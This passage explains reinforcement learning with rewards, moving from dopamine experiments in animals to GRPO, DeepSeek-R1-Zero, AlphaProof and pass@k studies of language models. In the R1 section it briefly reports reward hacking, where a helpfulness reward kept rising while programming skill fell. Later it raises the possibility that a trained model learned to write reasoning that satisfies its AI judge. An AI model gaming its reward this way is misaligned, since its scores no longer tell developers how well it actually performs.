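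The outcome matters a good deal for how brains assign credit but less for whether reward is enough, because rewards also drive the learning in Jeong's model. Evidence of dopamine signals unrelated to reward is more directly relevant to the 2021 hypothesis.

### Teaching signals without reward

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a value-free teaching signal in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of the brain's main target for dopamine. Their mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to choose the left or right port to get a reward. Dopamine in this region rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and it hardly responded to the reward.

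The dopamine signal fitted an action prediction error, the difference between what an animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. If a mouse goes left after half of all low tones, going left produces an error of 0.5. Once it goes left 90% of the time, the error is 0.1. As expected, the dopamine response shrank with practice. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, and it did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than usual. Artificially triggering dopamine in that part of the brain while a mouse was making a choice made the mouse more likely to repeat the choice on later trials, but did not make mice prefer a place where dopamine was triggered.

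In a computer model, a learner that used only this signal kept choosing at random, because the signal just strengthened whatever the learner had already done. A learner that used only reward prediction errors did learn the task, and one that used both signals learned faster. Similarly, silencing cells in the tail of the mice's striatum made little difference early in training, but consistently affected their choices once they were right more than about 65% of the time. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that animals find the right action through reward learning, then store it as a habit through repetition.

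So the brain does not rely on reward errors alone, even for a simple choice between two ports. But these habits still preserve actions that the mouse first took to get a reward, so they can help it get rewards even though they are not learned directly from reward. The 2021 hypothesis allows for this.

Learning about neutral events is further removed from reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) trained rats in sensory preconditioning, a task in which an animal first learns that one neutral cue comes before another, and only later that the second cue leads to a reward. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues before any reward was involved. When the rats later met the first cue again, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected a value that they could only have inferred. Reward did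 not teach the rats the link between the cues, but that knowledge became useful later, much as Silver and colleagues expect an agent to benefit from modelling its world.

### One reward or several drives

Vamplew and colleagues argue for separate rewards by pointing to the several internal goals that animals have evolved. Some evidence for such goals comes from the brain. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons can respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are similar in size. When a particular reward loses its appeal, the dopamine response to it falls at once. Several research groups now propose that different dopamine neurons serve several value functions in parallel.

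One of Burke and colleagues' experiments supports the same conclusion. Some mice heard a tone followed by sucrose about every ten minutes, and between these pairings they received two portions of chocolate milk without a tone. If all rewards counted equally, these mice should have needed about 27 pairings to learn that the tone predicted sucrose. They needed 12, not many more than mice that got no milk. How fast they learned about sucrose depended mostly on how often they got sucrose.

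Psychologists have also proposed drives that go beyond bodily needs. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), describe Clark Hull's theory that all motivation comes from needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and avoiding pain, or from things an animal has learned to associate with them. But hungry rats sometimes explore a new place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

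None of this rules out a single reward. A brain could keep separate values for food and water and add them up when it has to choose, giving water more weight when the animal is thirsty. The neurons that responded alike to apple and juice may do something like this. The total would be one number but hardly a simple reward, because it would have to account for hunger, thirst, pain, curiosity and the right balance between them, all of which evolution supplied in animals.

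### Behaviour that animals are born with

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Spiders hunt without being taught, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. Rewards in the animal's own lifetime cannot explain such behaviour, or that of the newborn gazelle Silver and colleagues describe. Zador thinks animals learn so quickly because they are born with brains already wired in useful ways.

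However, the genome cannot specify a large brain in full detail. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for building a brain, leaving many of the details to be learned from experience. But much of that learning could be learning to predict what comes next, as in Costa's rats, rather than learning from reward.

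Motives, like movements, can be innate. Singh and colleagues point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploring also keeps its appeal without food, whereas a cue that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal if the food stops coming. They conclude that animals evolved an innate motive to explore.

### Whether fitness is a reward

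Silver and colleagues can reply that evolution was itself maximising a reward, with reproductive success, or fitness, as the score. There is a real mathematical likeness. Suppose a population contains several inherited types that reproduce by copying themselves. If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population and leaves $f_i$ offspring on average, and the average over the whole population is $\bar f$, then in one generation its share changes by

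$$\Delta p_i = p_i\,\frac{f_i - \bar f}{\bar f}$$

The difference $f_i - \bar f$ acts like the advantage in a policy gradient, because types that do better than average become more common. If half the population leaves 1.1 offspring each and the other half leaves 1, the first half's share of the population grows from 50% to 52.4% in one generation.

Evolution does not always maximise fitness, because selection can lower a population's average. Suppose animals meet in pairs. Two sharers leave 3 offspring each and two hoarders leave 1 each, but when a hoarder meets a sharer, the hoarder leaves 4 and the sharer leaves none. Hoarders do better whoever they meet, so they take over a population of sharers, and the average number of offspring falls from 3 to 1. There may therefore be no overall score that goes up. The same can happen when several reward-maximising agents learn together, so this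 doesn't rule out comparing evolution with reward maximisation.

A larger difference is that no animal receives its fitness as a signal. An animal's brain never gets a count of its descendants, many of whom are born after the animal dies, so it cannot use that count to adjust its behaviour. Selection changes which genomes are common but not the connections in a living brain. Fitness is therefore a reward only for a whole population, with each lifetime as a single trial, and it explains little about how any one animal learns.

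### The best reward for a limited learner

An animal's own rewards, such as the taste of food, have to come from somewhere. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, note that reinforcement learning leaves this open. The 2010 study treats evolution as a search for a good reward:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

An agent learns throughout its life using reward $r$, and the history of that life, $h$, has fitness $F(h)$. The search averages this fitness over the environments the agent might be born into and keeps the reward that produces the highest average. That reward need not be a reward for fitness itself.

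Singh and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with boxes in two corners. A closed box always held food, but the agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of meals in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions. Some depended only on whether the agent had just eaten, and others also on whether the boxes were open.

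The best reward favoured eating, but it also gave the agent something for opening a box, which is worth nothing in itself. An agent with this reward learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. An agent with the best reward based only on eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed, and got fewer meals. In another version, the agent lived twice as long, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward led the agent to play with them anyway, so it was ready when the food appeared.

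The search found a reward that worked better than the best one for eating alone, and the improvement came from encouraging something like play. The improvement is the useful finding, since the best eating-only reward was among the candidates and the search was therefore bound to do at least as well. Given unlimited time, the agent's learning method could find the best way to earn a reward for meals, but in a short life it needed a reward that also encouraged the steps leading to a meal. Too much encouragement did harm, because some rewards led agents to keep opening boxes without stopping to eat.

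This complicates the claim that the choice of reward matters little. All these agents lived in the same worlds and learned by the same method, yet how well they fed themselves depended heavily on the details of their reward. A toy world with two boxes cannot show how far this holds for real animals, but the theory would predict the innate curiosity seen in children and rats.

Animals learn from rewards, and the dopamine experiments have shown a good deal about how. No one has proven that this learning is enough to produce natural intelligence, because every animal studied also inherited a brain and a set of drives.

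## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

Like a newborn animal, a language model has many abilities before its first reward, because it has learned to predict a very large amount of human text. Its reward can be much simpler than an animal's, such as 1 for a right answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

*Tulu 3* (2024) named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers had previously trained most chatbots with a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people will prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result. Such a program is harder to exploit, but it works only for tasks with a checkable result, such as a number or code that must pass tests.

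### How GRPO works

Training has to turn a reward for the whole answer into adjustments to the model's parameters. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at each point in the answer. This network is usually about as large as the model, and the reward is difficult to predict partway through because a model that reasons at length may later reverse what it wrote earlier.

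Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the value network with a comparison between answers. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. Each answer gets a reward.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
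4. Every token in an answer gets the resulting number as its advantage.
5. The method makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

In symbols, the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is that answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

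Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each token of a correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each token of a wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. A sensible first step in a wrong answer therefore gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that ruined it, and an irrelevant remark in a correct answer gets +1.73. The method relies on such errors averaging out over many answers, which makes training less efficient.

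The full objective, which training tries to maximise, adds two safeguards:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The sums run over the answers $i$ in a group and the tokens $t$ in each answer. $L_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. These probabilities can differ because developers often use one large batch of answers for several updates. Clipping keeps those updates from changing a token's probability too much based on answers from an earlier version of the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token's original probability was 10%, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises to 12% in a correct answer or falls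 to 8% in a wrong one.

The last term, $D_{i,t}$, limits how far the model drifts from a reference model, usually the one it started as. It is 0 when both models give the token the same probability and grows as the two probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Some developers leave this term out because its main purpose was to keep the model close to text that a learned reward model can score accurately, and a program that checks answers doesn't have that weakness.

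GRPO does not require a checking program. DeepSeekMath used it with a learned reward model and started from a model already trained on worked solutions. Later work started from a base model and used GRPO with a simple check.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards, like the system that never produces a valid proof. The same happens if all eight are correct. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer.

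The chance of getting a useful group depends on how good the model already is. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is mixed with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With 16 answers per group, a model that succeeds half the time almost always produces a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts produces a mixed group about 15% of the time, and one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts produces one in about every 625 groups. Like the XLand agent, which learned nothing when most tasks were too hard or too easy, a language model needs problems it can solve some but not all of the time.

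### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's best-known test of this kind of training produced the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*) started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped the usual stage of imitating worked answers because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

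The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code on tests. The other was for putting the reasoning between two markers before giving an answer. Neither part assessed the content of the reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same work, the questions covered maths, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct.

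The model trained for 10,400 steps. At each step, it learned from 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The limit on drift was loose, because $\beta$ was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The computing for this stage cost about $202,000, not counting the training of the base model.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question.

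The base model's training text ran to July 2024, so it could have included discussions of these problems. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. Results from a Chinese competition held after that date are therefore better evidence. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but had more conventional training, scored 43.2%.

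R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. In one algebra problem, an intermediate version interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. DeepSeek counted uses of ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, but its use rose sharply after step 8,000.

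Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 and report that length and performance jumped as a result, yet they attribute the longer reasoning entirely to the model's own adaptation. The model's use of the word "wait" rose at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much it would have risen under the old limit.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward penalised neither problem, since a correct answer earned the same in any mixture of languages. R1-Zero was also weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in four stages. The table compares the result of each stage with R1-Zero, using a test of following instructions, a rating for competitive programming, and AIME.

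| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions | Programming rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1,444 |
| 1. Imitating a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1,534 |
| 2. Rewards for correctness and for using one language | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1,687 |
| 3. Imitating about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1,746 |
| 4. Rewards for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2,029 |

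The examples in the first stage came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a more natural style. DeepSeek preferred first-person reasoning because users find it more engaging. The company warns that R1's vivid style mainly reflects these choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

R1 was much more useful than R1-Zero but is weaker evidence about simple rewards. It was trained to imitate hundreds of thousands of examples, and its last training stage used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used those two rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

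### What the base model could already do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition maths questions. Without any training on rewards, the model already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." So the rewards made self-checking more common but did not create it. This is not surprising, since DeepSeek reports that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning and many answers by OpenAI's models, which other people had posted on web pages.

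Liu and colleagues also tested whether self-checking helped. They took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes checked itself, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained self-checking with those that did not. On nearly half the questions, the answers with self-checking were no more accurate, so a phrase like "let me verify" is poor evidence of better reasoning. Self-checking could still help, because a model may be more likely to check itself after it has gone wrong.

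They then looked for other causes of the longer answers and found one in GRPO's formula, which divides by the answer's length, $L_i$. This spreads a wrong answer's penalty over its tokens. If the answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only a tenth of that when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

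Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has a reward 0.5 above average and an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its reward is 0.875 above average, which is 1.75 times as far, but its advantage is 2.65 times as large.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. In a test on a small model, accuracy was similar and wrong answers were much shorter. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied the R1-Zero recipe to various open base models, corrects the length problem by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group.

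This bias probably explains only part of why R1-Zero's answers grew longer. Liu and colleagues found that its correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model, and its wrong answers averaged 8,206, compared with 1,039. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias should have favoured shorter correct answers. The objective that Guo and colleagues published for R1-Zero also does not divide by answer length, unlike the one in DeepSeekMath. If R1-Zero used five to seven times as many reflective words in answers eight times as long, those words made up no larger a share of its writing than before.

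Some apparent gains from training with rewards also depend on how researchers measure the model's starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, averaged 33.1% on five maths tests when it received only the question. When Liu and colleagues put the question inside the instructions used for R1-Zero, it averaged 7.9%. Training with rewards brought it to about 40% in either case. The gain was therefore about 7 points from the higher starting score and about 32 from the lower one, and much of the larger gain only recovered what the unsuitable instructions had lost.

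Their most informative experiment changed the model's pre-training text but kept the reward and the training method the same. They used a small Llama model from Meta, with and without further pre-training on mathematical text. The scores are averages on the same five tests.

| Text added before training with rewards | Before rewards | After rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Mathematical web text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
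| Mathematical web text, then questions with answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The last model had the lowest score before rewards and the highest afterwards, so a model with a low initial score can still have something for rewards to reinforce. Without the additional text, the same rewards led to little improvement. Researchers still disagree about whether rewards can add abilities that a base model would not show even in many attempts.

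### AlphaProof and rewards from a proof checker

A model could earn DeepSeek's reward by reaching the right number through faulty reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids this by writing proofs in Lean, which checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of −1 for each step until Lean accepts the proof, so shorter proofs have higher returns. If a proof splits into branches of three and seven steps, only the longer one counts and the return is −7. This encourages the program to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

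AlphaProof searches for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves. Its network suggests steps and estimates how many remain, and the search tries the suggested steps in Lean. When the search succeeds, the network learns to predict the steps that worked. It does not learn from failed attempts, so in its main training it largely imitates its own successes.

The reward was simple, but DeepMind supplied a great deal else:

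- a network with 3 billion parameters, pre-trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text
- about 300,000 examples of single proof steps, taken from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library
- about 1 million problems in ordinary language, which a version of Google's Gemini model translated into about 80 million formal statements
- about 2,500 expert translations, which DeepMind used to start training the translator
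- about 3,500 problems that people had translated by hand
- the theorems and automatic proof tools already in Mathlib

Human proofs also remained in the main training, making up 10% of the examples. The 80 million statements did not all have to be faithful translations, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. Like XLand's task-selection software, the training system favoured problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time.

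Training with these rewards clearly improved the program. After its main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a small amount of search. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate program that solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal. Experts first translated the problems into Lean, and Gemini proposed answers where a problem asked for one.

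Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of additional training on variations of the problem. This method, called test-time reinforcement learning, generates simpler or more general versions of a hard problem for the program to train on first. Successes on these versions give the program something to learn from when its attempts at the original problem would all fail.

### What the simple reward acted on

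R1-Zero supports one part of the 2021 hypothesis quite well. Silver and colleagues expected an agent to develop abilities because they help it get a reward, even when the reward is not given for those abilities directly. Nobody rewarded R1-Zero for reasoning at length or reconsidering a step, but it did both far more often as its scores rose.

The results are much weaker evidence for the conjecture that trial and error can produce such abilities in practice, because both systems had first learned to predict human text. The 2021 paper allows an agent to get much of its knowledge from prediction, as Dreamer did by learning to predict the Minecraft world it was acting in. But R1-Zero and AlphaProof had learned from the writing of people who could already do mathematics, which is closer to the imitation that Silver and colleagues considered too limited.

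R1-Zero's environment also lacked the richness that the reward-is-enough hypothesis requires. It consisted of a question and a program that checked the answer, with no other agents and no lasting consequences. Under the hypothesis, an agent encounters variety in its environment, but much of the variety R1-Zero encountered was in its training text.

Researchers could test the conjecture more directly by giving the same questions and rewards to a network with random parameters. But with GRPO alone, nearly every group of answers would be entirely wrong, so the network would learn almost nothing from the rewards.

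## Experiments on whether reward training gives language models new abilities

Reward training sharply raised R1-Zero's AIME score. It may have given the model an ability that the base model lacked, or it may have taught the model to solve reliably many problems that the base model already solved occasionally. If reward training only makes a model more reliable, most of what the model can do came from predicting human text, and trial and error added few new abilities.

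### Pass@k and lucky guesses

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers often give the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves one of them in 20% of attempts and the other in 1%. After training with rewards, it solves the easier problem in 90% of attempts but never solves the harder one. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the base model 10.5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the easier problem and has a 63% chance of solving the harder one, so its average is about 82%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

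Researchers do not know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, count the correct ones, $c$, and work out how many of the possible groups of $k$ answers contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

When $k$ is large, a model can score well on pass@$k$ through lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random from that range would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1,024 of 64%. One correct answer in a thousand attempts is therefore weak evidence of ability, unless someone checks the reasoning or the answer is hard to guess, as with code that has to pass tests.

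### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the best-known comparison of this kind.

| Area | Models before the rewards | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
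| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

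Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

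After step 150, pass@1 on new problems rose by about 3 points, but pass@256 fell by more than 4. The model's answers also became less varied. Sampling tokens more randomly, until the answers were as varied as the base model's, recovered only part of the loss in pass@256.

The pattern has exceptions. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on MATH500 at $k=256$, all six trained models scored slightly higher (96.4% to 97.4%) than the base model (96.2%). Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference in either direction.

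Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers clearly beat the original at every $k$. This makes sense because a policy gradient can reinforce only what the model itself has written, while a teacher can supply solutions that the student would practically never produce. But R1's own reasoning came partly from training with rewards, so the result does not show that imitation can do without them.

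On the project's website, Yue and colleagues say they do not claim that reinforcement learning can never extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, and they allow that larger models and more data could change the outcome. They also discuss AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with rewards that solved four AIME problems its starting model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. What a model can solve therefore depends on how many attempts it gets, and a user limited to 64 would reasonably say that the rewards had added an ability.

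### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models catch up in mathematics partly by guessing. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer as correct only if the written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) is also sound. In the two-problem example, if the base model's rare successes on the harder problem were all guesses, its score with 100 attempts would fall from 82% to 50%, the same as the trained model's.

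Wen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with rewards on 17,000 mathematics problems. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had a small DeepSeek model judge each one several times and inspected some of its verdicts themselves. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model was trained and so could not have been in its training text.

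The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could solve the problems with sound reasoning if given enough attempts. It was absent on Minerva, probably because DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers and included no physics.

This is a fair correction to pass@k, but it relies on an AI judge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning that this particular judge finds no errors in. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand, after removing AIME problems whose answers a model could guess. On the hardest remaining problems that each model had solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These samples are too small to show how often base models guess.

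Programming is a better test because guessed code almost never passes. Yue and colleagues found that the original models overtook the trained ones on programming problems. But Wen and colleagues found that the trained model AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, even at large $k$. They got a similar result with another trained model, Skywork-OR1, whose lead at large $k$ came entirely from medium and hard problems. The outcome seems to depend on how developers trained the model and how hard the test is.

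Wen and colleagues also prove that a reward for the answer alone can favour sound reasoning. Let $q$ be the share of a model's answers with sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with a lower probability, $\beta$. With large groups of answers, the average advantages under GRPO are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

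where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $q$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, sound reasoning has an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound reasoning about −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common. But the proof assumes that the model sometimes reasons soundly already, so it is compatible with the view that rewards only strengthen what is there.

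The effect stops once every answer in a group is correct, even if some of the reasoning is wrong. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the training questions correctly almost every time. But for a typical question that the model almost always got right, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers.

In Wen and colleagues' 2025 version of the work, the score for sound reasoning on AIME 2024 rose noticeably within the first 20 training steps. A gain this fast is easier to explain if the model was using reasoning it already had.

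### Why the starting probability matters

In theory, the base model should limit what reward training can do. Foster and colleagues (2025) concluded that training with rewards is efficient only where the base model already gives good answers some probability. In 5 million attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will produce about 5,000 successes to reinforce, while a model that solves it once in 10 billion tries will almost certainly produce none.

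The total probability that a model gives to good answers is called its coverage. According to related work from 2025 on a "coverage principle", coverage predicts the success of later training better than the usual measure of pre-training, how well the model predicts text on average. A model may predict ordinary text very well and still give almost no probability to the unusual step that a proof depends on.

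The penalty for drifting from a reference model makes the role of the base model more exact. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the goal of training as maximising the average reward divided by a constant, $c$, minus a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. For a given question, the policy that does this best is

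$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/c}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/c}$. Suppose that factor is 150. A chance of one in 1,000 then becomes about 13%, while a chance of one in a million becomes only 0.015%.

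The formula also shows that training does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The ideal policy is at least as likely as the base model to solve each problem, so its pass@k could not be lower at any $k$. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured probably come from how training works in practice. The model uses the same parameters for every problem. If every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards do nothing to preserve the model's small chance of solving it, and updates for other problems can destroy that chance.

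### Longer training and new combinations of skills

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had often covered a single subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. They trained for longer on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Pass@256 kept falling in the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, so longer training alone does not seem to be enough, and the variety of tasks may matter more.

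A new ability might also be a new combination of old ones. For example, a model that can add and multiply may still fail at a problem that needs fifteen such operations in the right order. Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and reported substantial gains on artificial tasks that pre-training had hardly covered.

Outsiders do not know exactly what text a commercial base model was pre-trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pre-training their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. (This Yue is Xiang Yue, who did not work on the comparison of base and trained models.) Software generated each problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which, so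 the researchers could control how many arithmetic operations it needed. They also checked every step automatically and counted a solution only if both the steps and the answer were right, so lucky guesses did not affect the scores.

In one experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained copies of the model with GRPO on problems of different difficulty and compared pass@128.

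- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, rewards raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever training problems the researchers used.
- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, and on those with 15 to 20, which it almost never solved, rewards raised pass@128 when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations.
- Training problems that were much easier or much harder did not reliably produce this gain.

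Pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points. This is good evidence that rewards can extend a model's abilities, since the model came to solve problems longer than any in its pre-training text. The result also fits the theory, because the useful training problems were ones the base model already solved sometimes. Zhang and colleagues call this range the "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but can solve given many attempts, and choosing again as the model improves.

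Another experiment varied the setting of the problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pre-training included problems of every length in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training text, reward training did not extend the model's skills to it. At 1%, the model could learn to solve even 20-operation problems there. The base model therefore needed enough simple examples from the second setting, but no examples of its longer problems.

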